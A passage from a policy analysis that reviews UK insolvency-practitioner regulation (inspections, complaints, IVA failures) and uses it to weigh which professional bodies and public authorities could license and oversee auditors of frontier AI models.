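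An inspector who reads three of Ruth's 60 files will find a fault that she repeats in every case, such as a faulty template for reports to creditors. Occasional misconduct is much easier to miss. If she had sold assets cheaply to friends in three of the 60 cases, an inspector who chose three files at random would have only about a one in seven chance of picking any of them. Inspectors can improve those odds by choosing files that look risky, such as those involving sales to people connected with the company.

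If the inspector finds nothing serious, the visit ends with a satisfactory report. Otherwise a committee may order another visit, monitor the practitioner more closely, impose a penalty, restrict or withdraw the licence, or refer the matter for disciplinary action.

The IPA also issues advisory notices, which give a practitioner a deadline for improving some aspect of their work. They usually deal with technical breaches too minor for formal action. The IPA doesn't publish them, but it considers them when it next assesses the practitioner's risk, so a notice may bring the next visit forward.

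An earlier Insolvency Service review of the bodies found that their visits identified concerns effectively, but that the regulatory or disciplinary results sometimes fell short of what the agency expected. For example, in its *IPA monitoring report*, the agency found that when a committee received an unsatisfactory report on a practitioner, it would order a follow-up visit or pass specific matters to the investigation committee, without a clear overall strategy for the practitioner. The agency recommended a single document that all the committees and staff could consult.

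### What the visits found in 2024

According to the Insolvency Service, the four bodies recognised at the time completed 364 routine and 13 targeted visits in 2024. The table shows the results of the routine visits.

| | ICAEW | IPA | ICAS | Chartered Accountants Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visits | 126 | 221 | 12 | 5 |
| Satisfactory reports | 72 | 202 | 4 | 3 |
| Advisory notices | None reported | 224 | None reported | None reported |
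| Further visits | 6 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 19 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalties or consent orders | 9 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Licences restricted | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Licences withdrawn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disciplinary referrals | 19 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A single visit can have several outcomes, so the outcomes don't add up to the number of visits. The IPA reported satisfactory results for 91% of its routine visits, compared with 57% at ICAEW. But the IPA also issued slightly more advisory notices than it made visits, so many of its practitioners probably received a notice even though their visits were rated satisfactory.

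The 13 targeted visits led to eight satisfactory reports and only one penalty, even though bodies make these visits when they already have some reason for concern.

Practitioners very rarely lost their licences. ICAEW withdrew one licence after a visit because the holder had serious gaps in legally required filings. It restricted six others but had lifted two of the restrictions by the end of the year. ICAS investigated and dismissed all three of its disciplinary referrals, though it expelled one member in 2024 for failings that included poor financial controls.

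The bodies also published 63 sanctions that year, including 46 from the IPA, 16 from ICAEW and one from ICAS. Sanctions can follow a complaint or a visit, and many consist of a severe reprimand, a fine and an order to pay costs. ICAEW fined one practitioner £25,000 and ordered them to pay another £25,000 in costs for failings that included selling a company's assets to a connected party without a valuation or adequate marketing.

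The fines follow no obvious scale. One IPA practitioner failed to file at least 57 progress reports at Companies House and paid a £2,000 fine. Another filed at least 18 late or not at all and paid £5,000. There may have been good reasons for the difference, such as illness or a previous offence, but the published summaries don't give any.

### How often a practitioner can expect a visit

At the start of 2024, 1,257 practitioners were taking appointments. There were 377 visits that year, an average of one visit per practitioner every 3.3 years.

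However, 71 of those visits were part of a special IPA scheme for firms that handle very large numbers of personal debt arrangements. Excluding them leaves 306 visits and raises the average interval to 4.1 years. The IPA's own average rises from 2.4 years to 3.5, and ICAEW's is 4.6 years.

These are rough averages from a single year. The official figures cover visits the bodies concluded in 2024, including some that began in 2023, but not those still unfinished in December. ICAEW's own count of 153 reviews is 22 higher than the official one, probably because the two cover different things. Using ICAEW's count would reduce its interval to 4.0 years. The 4.1-year figure excludes visits under the special scheme but still includes the practitioners who received them, so it slightly overstates the gap between visits for everyone else.

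The time between inspections also varies around the average because the bodies choose whom to inspect by risk. A practitioner with a clean record and a small caseload should expect to wait longer than four years, while one who worries the body may be inspected every year. A low-risk practitioner can therefore begin and finish a liquidation between two visits. An inspector can still review the closed file, but by then the creditors may have little chance of recovering any loss.

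### A complaint through the Gateway

Between visits, the bodies depend largely on others to report problems. Suppose the timber supplier believes the liquidator sold the saws to a friend for too little. The supplier should first complain to the liquidator. Under R3's *Insolvency Guidance Paper* (2025), practitioners should acknowledge a complaint promptly, establish the facts as quickly as possible and keep the complainant informed.

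If the answer doesn't satisfy the supplier, they can then complain through the Complaints Gateway, which the Insolvency Service runs. It takes complaints about any practitioner, so the supplier needn't know which body issued the licence. Staff read the complaint form and the evidence and decide whether the recognised body should consider the case. They would probably reject a complaint that 20p in the pound is too little, because a poor return is often an effect of insolvency. They also reject complaints about commercial decisions. A complaint about a sale to a friend without a valuation would be much more likely to reach the body.

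A complainant can appeal against a rejection, but Insolvency Service figures show that only one of the 39 appeals in 2024 succeeded.

Complaints rose by 47% in 2025, from 656 to 966, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *Response to the Insolvency Service 2025 Annual Review of Insolvency Practitioner Regulation* (2026). R3 reports that only 166 of them were referred to the recognised bodies. Referrals rose by only about 15%.

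| Year | Complaints received | Referred to a recognised body | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 782 | 371 | 47% |
| 2021 | 810 | 423 | 52% |
| 2022 | 688 | 212 | 31% |
| 2023 | 750 | 169 | 23% |
| 2024 | 656 | 144 | 22% |
| 2025 | 966 | 166 | 17% |

The Insolvency Practitioners Association suggests that consumer AI tools may explain some of the increase, because they make it easy to write a long and detailed complaint, but it offers no data to support this. Many of the extra complaints may have been premature. In 2025, over half of closures happened because the complainant hadn't yet complained to the practitioner, compared with 6% in 2024. But the share was 27% in 2023, so the Gateway may also have changed how it applies or records this rule.

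The longer trend matters more. In 2020 nearly half of all complaints reached a recognised body, but by 2025 only about a sixth did. The 2021 figure is unusually high because it includes 94 complaints about one case. The Gateway's staff may have become better at filtering out complaints with no merit, or they may be rejecting more valid ones. In 2024 they closed 205 complaints because the complainant didn't reply to a request for more information. Some complainants presumably had no case, but others may have lacked the documents or the energy to continue.

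R3 divides the 966 complaints by the more than 148,000 insolvencies in 2025 to get a complaint rate of 0.6%. This rate is a weak measure of satisfaction. A personal debt arrangement often lasts five or six years, so people who complained in 2025 could have entered theirs in 2021, and there are far more live cases than new ones. Many people with a grievance also never complain.

Recognised bodies can be slow to investigate complaints. At the end of 2024, 66 complaints had been open for more than a year, down from 70 a year earlier. ICAEW had 44 of them and the IPA had 21, and the oldest dated from 2018. The bodies also opened 110 complaints in 2024 after direct approaches, press reports, referrals from their own committees or intelligence from the Insolvency Service.

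A complainant who thinks the professional body handled the case badly can go back to the Insolvency Service, but few do. The Service considered two such complaints in 2024, both about ICAS, and upheld neither.

### Mass-market debt arrangements

The individual voluntary arrangement, or IVA, is the hardest test of this system. In an IVA, a person who can't pay their debts agrees to make affordable monthly payments, usually for five or six years, and the creditors typically write off the remaining debt. A practitioner first acts as "nominee", checking the proposal and putting it to the creditors. If the creditors approve it, a practitioner becomes its "supervisor", collects the payments, deducts fees and distributes the rest to the creditors.

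A suitable IVA can save someone from bankruptcy and give creditors more than they would otherwise get, but an unsuitable one can do a lot of damage. A warehouse worker with few assets and very little left each month after rent and food might qualify for a debt relief order, which usually cancels the debts after 12 months. If an adviser steers them into an IVA instead, they could struggle with the payments for two years, see most of the money go on fees, and then face their creditors again when the arrangement fails. The firm earns its fees from the IVA, so it has a reason to recommend one.

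The Insolvency Service's *Individual Voluntary Arrangements* (2024) records that over 64,000 people in England and Wales entered an IVA in 2023. Five firms handled more than half of these IVAs. The Insolvency Practitioners Association regulates 71% of the IVA market.

#### How inspectors check a high-volume firm

The practitioner in a small practice like Ruth's old firm knows most of the cases. In a high-volume firm, one practitioner may be responsible for thousands of debtors they have never spoken to, and unqualified staff may do most of the work. The practitioner may be an employee with no say in how the firm is run.

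The recognised bodies inspect **volume providers** differently. A firm or practitioner is a volume provider if, in the past 12 months, it has handled at least 1,000 individual voluntary arrangements (IVAs) as nominee, 5,000 as supervisor, or 2,000 trust deeds, the Scottish equivalent. The Insolvency Service's *Monitoring Volume Individual Voluntary Arrangement and Protected Trust Deed Providers* calls for a visit every year, and a body that skips one must record its reasons.

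Inspectors examine how the firm operates as well as its files. They look at how it trains staff and whether it pays them commission, read its call scripts, check any software that helps choose a debt solution, and listen to recorded conversations. They also trace creditors' money through the firm's accounts.

Inspectors then check case files to see whether the system works in practice. The sample must include failed arrangements, proposals that creditors rejected and cases in which the debtor pays less than £100 a month. If the same fault recurs, the body has to decide whether it reflects separate mistakes or a firm-wide failing.

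This inspection is much more demanding than the one Ruth would face. In 2024 the IPA's scheme for volume providers produced 78 satisfactory reports, 99 advisory notices, one formal warning and five penalties. Nobody in the scheme had a licence restricted or withdrawn after a visit, and inspectors referred no one for disciplinary action.

#### What independent researchers found

In November 2023 the Insolvency Service commissioned the accountancy firm RSM to examine how firms set up individual voluntary arrangements (IVAs). The researchers looked only at the 10,170 arrangements that had both begun and failed between 17 September 2021 and 17 September 2023. The Insolvency Service asked practitioners for the records of 412 of these, chosen at random within four periods, and obtained records for 310.

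RSM's team compared each case with the professional standard for IVAs and with the IVA protocol, a voluntary agreement on how providers and creditors should handle straightforward cases. It looked for faults in eight categories, such as inaccurate income figures or a failure to explain other debt solutions, and weighted each fault by how much it might affect the arrangement's success. A case that scored three or more counted as "poor take-on", meaning it had been set up badly.

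Of the 310 cases, 185 (60%) reached that threshold. Another 46 had lesser faults, and 79 followed best practice. Problems with the debtor's income and spending appeared in 75% of the poor cases. In about half, the provider hadn't made sure the debtor understood the terms. In a similar share, the debtor had rejected another solution for bad reasons that nobody corrected.

The most useful result for anyone designing inspections is that an inspector who relied on paperwork would probably have missed much of the bad advice. Where the researchers had a recording of the main advice call, they judged 83% of cases to be poor. Where they had none, they scored the call as compliant unless other evidence showed otherwise, and judged 29% of cases to be poor. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Call data was missing in 43% of cases, even though providers had to keep recordings or detailed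 notes.

The true rate in this group was therefore probably higher than 60%. Colleagues reviewed 64 of the cases again and changed the verdict on 11, ten of them from acceptable to poor, which also suggests a higher rate.

The Insolvency Service sampled IVAs that failed early because it expected to find more bad practice there, so the 60% figure doesn't apply to IVAs in general. Providers supplied no usable records for a quarter of the sample, partly because two firms had collapsed. The scoring involved judgement, and the researchers did not try to establish whether any practitioner was guilty of misconduct.

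If firms improperly set up 60% of the 10,170 IVAs that failed early, that makes about 6,100 cases, or nearly 4% of the roughly 159,000 IVAs registered in the same period. This is a minimum for the overall rate, because the study did not examine the other IVAs and firms may have improperly set up some of those too.

The researchers also found no material difference between debtors who came to an IVA provider through an introducer and those who approached the provider directly. This casts doubt on the explanation of many critics, who blamed introducers for passing debtors to providers in return for referral fees. Among introduced cases, 66% were poor when the Financial Conduct Authority regulated the introducer, against 53% when it did not. The Authority banned debt advice firms from taking these fees, with full effect from October 2023. The ban may have removed a bad incentive, but it could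 not have solved the problem alone.

#### How the regulators responded

The Insolvency Service asked the recognised bodies to agree action plans with practitioners at volume providers. Firms were to keep proper call recordings, revise their staff training and improve their own quality checks. On the day the research appeared, the IPA's chief inspector reminded practitioners of the standards they had to meet (Holland (2024), in *Important notice*).

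The Insolvency Practitioners Association (2024) also questioned how much the research proved. It called the focus narrow and noted that the sample was under 0.2% of all IVAs registered in the period and around 3% of those that had failed. The small percentages are not a serious objection, because a random sample of 310 gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which would be nearly the same if the population were ten times larger. The narrow focus is a better objection, since most IVAs don't fail within two years (14.4% of those registered in 2021 did).

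The 60% can't fairly be compared directly with the IPA's 2024 inspection results to judge how much its inspectors missed. The arrangements in the study were older, the bodies had adopted a stricter standard in March 2023, and an advisory notice may have been the right response to some of the faults. The contrast is still uncomfortable, because the Insolvency Service had already reported "significant concerns" about how volume IVA firms operated and how the bodies regulated them, and years of closer inspection had not prevented thousands of badly prepared arrangements.

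A revised IVA protocol followed on 1 April 2025. According to the Insolvency Practitioners Association, it makes a "Key Facts" document compulsory and has clearer rules on home ownership and on who an IVA is suitable for. A short factual document should help with one of the most common problems in the study, which was that debtors didn't understand the terms. It will help less when an adviser has adjusted a debtor's income figures to make an IVA look affordable.

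There is little evidence yet on whether the protocol has worked. Stakeholders spoke favourably about the IVA changes in interviews for IFF Research's *Confidence in the Regime 2026* (2026), but the researchers chose them for their varied experience, not as a representative sample. IVAs made up 45% of the complaints that the Gateway referred in 2025, up from 40% the year before, though many of those complaints probably concerned arrangements that began under the old protocol. Repeating RSM's study with newer cases would give a much clearer answer.

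### Why low sanction rates are hard to interpret

The 63 published sanctions in 2024 amount to one for every 24 practitioners, though a few people received more than one. R3 concludes from similar results in the 2025 review that "non-compliance remains uncommon". That could be right, because practitioners have passed a hard examination and could lose their livelihood, and the prospect of a visit may keep them careful even if the visit finds nothing.

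The number of sanctions depends both on how often practitioners break the rules and on how often they are caught and punished. With 1,500 practitioners, for example, there would be 60 sanctions whether one in 25 did something seriously wrong and the professional bodies caught them all, or one in five did and the bodies caught a fifth of them.

Some misconduct probably goes unnoticed, because inspectors see only a few files and the people harmed may not know it. For example, a debtor who has never heard of debt relief orders has no reason to complain about not being offered one. Creditors often have little to gain from complaining. Other research for the Insolvency Service in 2024 found that in 70% of the creditors' voluntary liquidations it examined, the assets brought in less than £10,000. Fellow practitioners are better placed to recognise bad work, but they made only 13 of the 144 complaints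 referred that year.

Sales to people connected with an insolvent company raise the same difficulty. When an administrator has arranged such a sale in advance, the buyer usually obtains an opinion from an independent evaluator on whether the terms are reasonable. In 2024 the recognised bodies reported 394 of these opinions, and the evaluators were satisfied every time. The requirement may have discouraged bad deals. Evaluators may also be reluctant to reject a sale, or buyers may choose evaluators who won't reject theirs.

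The bodies are also hard to compare with one another. The IPA's high sanction count partly reflects its large share of the troubled IVA market. The IPA publishes its methods for assessing risk and says the other bodies are less open about theirs, so outsiders can't tell whether one body visits riskier practitioners or just inspects them differently. Its chief executive, Boo (2026), called the official statistics "misleading without context" in *IPA Insolvency Practitioner newsletter, July 2026*. The IPA has an interest in saying so because it wants a single regulator, but the figures support the complaint.

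Some of the figures don't agree with each other. The 2024 review gives a total of 144 complaints referred to the bodies, but its figures for the individual bodies add up to 151. It also lists 78 satisfactory reports from the 71 visits to volume providers, without explaining the difference. The table of visit outcomes shows six restricted licences for ICAEW and the table of sanctions shows none, presumably because the sanctions table counts only disciplinary decisions.

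Better definitions would make the bodies easier to compare, but they wouldn't show how much misconduct the bodies miss. Finding that out would require an independent reviewer to re-examine a random sample of cases, including ones that had already passed inspection, as RSM did for failed IVAs. The Insolvency Service's planned 2026 to 2027 review of how the profession's standards work and are enforced would be a good opportunity to try this.

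## Which authority and which bodies could license AI auditors

Someone has to set the examination, inspect the auditors and deal with complaints. The government could leave this to professional bodies in insolvency because, when Parliament created the licence, there was already a distinct job to restrict, people who did it for a living, and bodies used to disciplining their members. Frontier AI auditing does not fully meet any of these three conditions.

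### What would have to exist first

Parliament would need to decide what only a licensed auditor may do. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur made an early and very broad proposal in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023). Under it, a new statutory professional, the "AI Architect", would have to sign off certain AI systems during development and again at deployment. The Architect's professional duties would override the employer's wishes, the law would protect the Architect from dismissal for carrying out those duties, and a regulator could strike off a bad Architect. NiFhaolain and colleagues argued that companies exist partly to shield individuals from liability, so AI rules would work better if a named person had to answer for each system. But the Architect could be on the developer's own staff, which makes the role closer to an in-house solicitor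 than to an outside auditor.

According to the same paper, every Canadian province and territory restricts the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work under its own law. Engineers Canada, the national umbrella body, has found regulation of the work troublesome because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development. A law that reserved "testing AI models" for licensed auditors would have the same problem, since it would also cover doctoral students, journalists and the developers' own safety teams. Reserving only the signing of statutory audit reports would avoid this.

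AI auditing shows some signs of being a profession. Brundage and colleagues include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which test or assess AI systems, though they did not necessarily write on their employers' behalf. They agree on a definition of the work and on much of what doing it well would involve. But no organisation is responsible for holding a disciplinary hearing if an auditor ignores all of this.

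Britain has experienced professional regulators, but they know little about frontier AI, and few frontier AI experts have experience as regulators.

### Accountants, computer scientists or a new body

#### The accountancy institutes

ICAEW is the strongest candidate on regulatory experience. At the end of 2025, it had 761 licensed insolvency practitioners and 1,835 registered audit firms, and it completed 1,314 investigations during the year, according to its *Regulation and Conduct Annual Report 2025*. It already answers to the Insolvency Service, the Financial Reporting Council and three other oversight regulators, so it would be used to external supervision. It also knows how to examine candidates on sampling, evidence and conflicts of interest, which make up much of a compliance audit.

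ICAEW would have to hire or borrow people who could judge tests of a model's hacking skills. It would also have a conflict of interest. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* notes that firms already offer third-party AI assurance in the UK. Some of these are large accountancy firms whose partners are ICAEW members, so ICAEW might be tempted to design a licence that suited accountants better than security researchers.

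ICAEW has followed AI assurance closely, but regulating the field would cost much more than following it. Two other accountancy bodies gave up insolvency licensing because they had too few practitioners, and AI auditing would start with even fewer.

#### The computing and engineering bodies

BCS, which leads the government's consortium on AI assurance, is the most willing candidate. It called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the consortium existed. In September 2026 its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a Scottish software conference that the AI industry needed to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*).

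BCS is closer to the technology than ICAEW is, but it has less experience of making disciplinary decisions that take away someone's livelihood. A software developer whom BCS expels can keep working, because nobody needs its permission to write software. An AI auditor who lost a compulsory licence would lose their income and might well challenge the decision in court, so BCS would need investigators, independent tribunals and enough money to defend such cases. Many of its members also work in the industry that the auditors would examine.

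BCS says that AI assurance matters to several professions, and it wants their professional bodies to work together. The UK Cyber Security Council, for example, would be better placed than BCS to set a specialist exam on assessing whether an intruder could steal a model.

#### A new specialist body

A new body could recruit the people who already test frontier models and could write rules specific to their work. The Insolvency Practitioners Association began similarly, as a discussion group of specialists. But 50 auditors would all know one another. In a dispute about one auditor's work, most of the people qualified to judge it would be the auditor's former colleagues or competitors. Lay members could make up half of each disciplinary committee, as they do in insolvency, but they would depend on the specialists to explain the evidence.

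| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAEW or another accountancy institute | Strong on audit and discipline, weak on models | Members' firms sell AI assurance | Interested, but has not offered to license AI auditors |
| BCS or another computing body | Better on technology, little experience of compulsory licensing | Many members work in the industry | High |
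| New specialist body | Strongest on models, none yet on discipline | Everyone would know everyone | Unknown, since nobody has founded it |

One body could examine AI auditors and another could supervise them. The law on company audit already treats training and examining auditors as a separate role from supervising them. Four accountancy bodies do both, while the Association of International Accountants and the Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy award qualifications but do not supervise auditors. The AI work could likewise be divided according to what each body already understands, with BCS running the examination alongside specialists from the testing organisations, and ICAEW inspecting and disciplining the people who passed.

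### Which public authority could oversee them

#### A ministry

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the AI assurance roadmap and set up the consortium. If DSIT oversaw the licensing bodies, a minister would answer to Parliament for their failures, as the business secretary does in insolvency.

But DSIT also promotes the industry. In the roadmap, the UK government hopes to make Britain "the most attractive home for businesses seeking to adopt AI" and to help the assurance market grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to over £18.8 billion by 2035. Suppose a developer is choosing between London and Paris for a new research centre and complains that British auditors are too strict. DSIT would be negotiating over the centre while also deciding whether the auditors' professional body was doing its job.

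#### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has knowledge that the other candidates lack, and there is a good argument that a public body should carry out the most sensitive tests itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, in areas such as civil aircraft, company accounts and medical software. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, or a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, for example, officials are heavily involved at every stage, whereas for the security of radio devices they only check the private auditors who examine the devices.

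Frontier AI scores high on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially "white-box" tests, which examine a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which have partial access to them. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance and security audits, along with "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The study describes who does which audits in nine industries but did not measure whether the audits worked, so it is better evidence of what governments usually do than of what they should do.

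The same paper advises AI safety institutes to test models directly and also to review other people's audits. Combining the two is risky if a review can lead to someone losing a licence. Suppose the AI Security Institute tests a model and finds that it gives no useful help with biological weapons, but a licensed auditor later reports that it does. The developer complains that the auditor is incompetent. The institute then has to rule on the complaint, and if it sides with the auditor, it admits that its own test missed a danger.

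The institute also needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. If it disciplined an auditor for being too lenient with a developer, that developer might be less willing to give the institute access next time. The Insolvency Service faced a milder version of this objection when ministers proposed to make it the single insolvency regulator.

Even without the licensing power, the institute could write test methods, lend examiners to the professional bodies and advise on technical complaints, except those about models it had tested. According to techUK, the institute and the National Physical Laboratory already anchor the consortium's work on measurement and innovation.

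#### An existing regulator

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has the most relevant experience of supervising professional bodies. Its staff accompany the bodies' inspectors on visits, re-examine finished files, sit in on committees and review disciplinary cases, according to *The Financial Reporting Council's report on its supervision of the professional bodies* (2026). They also meet candidates for some of the bodies' top jobs and assess them against the FRC's criteria. When a body falls short of its delegation agreement, the FRC normally gives it 12 months to fix the problem.

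The FRC's future is unsettled, because the government has a draft bill on audit reform and ministers already refer to a possible successor. The FRC would also have to learn about AI almost from scratch. But as the oversight authority, it would need to judge whether a professional body is investigating complaints properly, and that task is much the same in any profession. It could get technical advice from the AI Security Institute.

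UKAS, the national accreditation body, is another possibility. It could check whether a licensing body ran its examination consistently, but a compulsory licence would also need an authority with statutory powers to fine a body or order it to reopen a case.

On balance, the FRC or its successor looks like the best of these, provided the AI Security Institute has a formal duty to advise it. DSIT could still write the legislation and answer to Parliament for the whole system.

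### What oversight would cost

The £610 insolvency levy raises about £0.9 million a year. Raising the same amount from 50 AI auditors would cost them about £18,000 each, a serious expense for a sole practitioner or a small non-profit, especially if its staff spent only part of their time on audits.

The levy looks much smaller when spread over the hours of audit work. If five developers each commissioned an audit of 4,000 hours a year, it would add £45 to each of the 20,000 hours. If the developers paid it directly, each would owe £180,000. A company that counts as "large" under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, so this would be a very small expense. Auditors would probably pass the levy on to their clients, but a flat fee per auditor would still discourage small firms and part-time specialists from entering the market. Charging the developers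 would avoid this. Stein and colleagues also favour a mixture of public money and industry fees.

The £0.9 million covers only supervision of the licensing bodies and might pay for ten staff. The bodies would have to raise more money for examinations, inspections and hearings. Audits by the state would cost far more. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US could need hundreds of public employees to do them.

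Each additional licensing body also raises the cost of regulation, because it needs its own inspectors, committees and managers. The best British estimate of the cost of this duplication comes from the Insolvency Service's *Review of Insolvency Practitioner Regulation* (2021), which assessed the plan to replace four recognised bodies with one regulator. It estimated that practitioners would save £2.3 million a year in fees, or nearly £1,500 for each of the 1,570. The plan as a whole still had a net cost of £5.5 million over ten years, but about 70% of its continuing costs came from a separate proposal to regulate firms.

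The agency that wanted to become the regulator made these forecasts, and it had not costed the new regulator's computer systems or recruitment. The basic point still holds, and it matters more for AI auditing because far fewer people would share the cost of a second body.

### A single auditor of auditors

The non-profit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would avoid having several competing bodies. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules.

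The main attraction of a single non-profit regulator is that it combines speed with public authority. It can pay higher salaries than a ministry and change its standards faster than Parliament can change a law, while the government's final approval gives those standards legitimacy. Auditors could not switch to a more lenient regulator, and because the regulator would have no members, it would not have to discipline the people who elect its council.

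Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create the auditor of auditors, but the "AI evaluation ecosystem" to set up the accreditation programme, with different tiers and endorsements for specialists. If practitioners ran the programme and a separate body could overrule them, the result would be a professional body with an oversight regulator above it, as in the insolvency model.

A single regulator could also become too friendly with the big auditors or fall behind the technology, and there would be no second body to show that better regulation was possible. Brundage and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality, with the results made public. Studies paid for by AI companies would themselves need protection from those companies' influence, but they could reveal that the regulator was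 failing before it led to a disaster.

British ministers thought the insolvency profession was too small to pay for a new independent regulator. A levy on AI developers would pay for a regulator of AI auditors, but the regulator would still need experts. Perhaps 50 people in Britain could lead a frontier audit, and if the regulator hired ten of them, a fifth fewer would be available to lead audits.

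### Licensing by the state

A government could also license auditors itself, as the FRONTIER Act would do in the United States and as British ministers did for some insolvency practitioners until 2015. That would make it clear who was responsible for a bad decision. Officials could also consider classified intelligence that they could not easily share with a professional body's committee, such as evidence that a terrorist group was trying to use a particular model.

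State licensing would also be the quickest way to start. Parliament could name an authority and let it approve the first auditors without waiting for a professional body to write its rules, recruit inspectors and gain recognition. With only 50 applicants, a small team could read every application properly.

Licensing by a government agency risks political pressure and a shortage of experts. A minister who wanted a developer to invest in Britain could obstruct an auditor the developer disliked, and a professional body could resist this more easily than a civil servant could. The agency would also have to compete for a small number of experts with developers, who pay far more.

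The two approaches could be used in sequence, with the state licensing the first auditors under temporary powers and handing over to a professional body once there were enough auditors to support one. Parliament should set the test for the handover at the start, such as a minimum number of licence holders and a working disciplinary system, because agencies rarely choose to close a licensing department once they have built one.

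### What Britain has done with auditors, accountants and actuaries

#### Company audit

Company audit, like insolvency practice, has professional bodies overseen by a public authority, but the audit authority, the FRC, has a stronger position than the Insolvency Service. By law it is the competent authority for audit, so it remains responsible for the tasks it delegates. It inspects the audits of public interest entities, which include listed companies, banks and insurers. It delegates much of the regulation of other audits to four recognised supervisory bodies: ICAEW, ICAS, Chartered Accountants Ireland and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA).

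The system has 3,422 registered audit firms. In 2026 the FRC concluded that all four bodies still met the conditions for recognition, but it found that some were taking too long over disciplinary cases and required the bodies with the worst delays to produce action plans. According to the audit policy group CPIA (2026), 79% of the 116 audits in the FRC's own inspections needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, and the number needing significant improvement fell from ten to three.

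This arrangement would leave professional bodies little to do in AI auditing. The FRC delegates because thousands of smaller companies need auditors and a mistake in one set of accounts does limited damage. The few frontier developers are more like the banks and listed companies whose audits the FRC inspects itself. A British regulator that followed this precedent would inspect every frontier audit directly and leave the professional bodies to run the examination, training and register. They could take on inspections later if the law extended compulsory audits to smaller AI companies.

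#### Money laundering

In October 2025, the UK government decided to move a different task, anti-money-laundering supervision, from professional bodies to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Lawyers and accountants must check that their clients are not laundering money. Twenty-two professional bodies supervise how well they do this, and the tax authority supervises firms that belong to none of those bodies. Under the government's *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025), the FCA would replace all 23 supervisors.

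The government had first tried oversight through a small office inside the FCA, which had supervised the professional bodies since 2018, much as the Insolvency Service does in insolvency. It considered giving that office more powers, reducing the number of professional bodies, creating a single public supervisor for the professions, or creating a single public supervisor covering every sector. It chose the single supervisor for the professions because it thought one public body would be more consistent, share intelligence with the police more easily and punish offenders more firmly.

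The consultation received 95 responses. Lawyers and accountants mostly favoured a stronger oversight office, while banks, public bodies and civil society groups mostly preferred a single public supervisor. Hardly any respondents wanted to keep professional bodies but reduce their number.

The change needs an Act of Parliament. The Financial Services and Markets Bill has passed the House of Lords, and MPs gave it a second reading on 10 November 2026, according to *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI. About 60,000 firms will move to the FCA. The Treasury minister Lord Pitt-Watson expects the first to move before the end of 2028 and the rest by mid-2030 (Rose, 2026, *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028*).

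The professions have opposed the plan. Rose reports that Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that professional groups were "utterly dismayed" and that she understood the FCA wanted the bodies to keep providing guidance and education unpaid. Lord Vaux objected that many firms would now have two regulators. The Law Society of Scotland has warned that the change will weaken the fight against economic crime and could raise costs for homebuyers, according to Scottish Legal News' *Law Society*. These groups stand to lose work or pay higher fees, but the complaint about guidance deserves attention because the knowledge of a professional body's staff is still needed after the body loses its licence.

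RUSI supports the transfer but warns that before 2030 the professional bodies will still be responsible for firms that are due to leave them, and the bodies' staff will have little reason to open difficult cases. A temporary AI licensing authority would have the same problem in its last two years.

#### Actuaries

Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister who announced the money-laundering decision, wrote to the FRC and the actuaries' professional body in the same week of October 2025 to rule out statutory regulation of actuaries "at this time". *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury published the letters in November 2026. The money-laundering decision therefore does not show that ministers have turned against professional bodies in general.

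Actuaries calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. Their professional body, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, voluntarily accepts oversight by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The FRC sets technical standards, supervises the institute and investigates cases that raise important public concerns. The institute sets ethical standards and handles other disciplinary cases. In 2025 the institute had 1,082 members with practising certificates, and the FRC found its regulation effective, with no material backlog of disciplinary cases.

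Actuaries have one body, whereas money-laundering supervision is split among 23 supervisors. Ministers gave this fragmentation as a main reason for reforming money-laundering supervision, but that reason would not apply to a single new body for AI auditors. Their argument about enforcement would still apply, because an AI auditors' body might be as reluctant as a solicitors' body to punish its own members.

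The actuaries' arrangement could also be a first step for AI auditing. BCS, or a new body, could sign a similar agreement with the FRC as soon as it had a register and a code of ethics, without waiting for legislation. The agreement would not amount to a licence, because an auditor could escape its requirements by resigning from the body. But before Parliament gave the body power to decide who could work as an AI auditor, the agreement would show whether it could handle complaints.

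### Whether competing bodies would raise standards

Competition between licensing bodies has some benefits. One body might develop a better examination or a faster complaints procedure, and the others would have to catch up. Applicants treated unfairly by one body could apply to another, and practitioners could move if their own body stopped licensing, as several insolvency bodies have. A body focused on security might attract people who would never join an accountancy institute.

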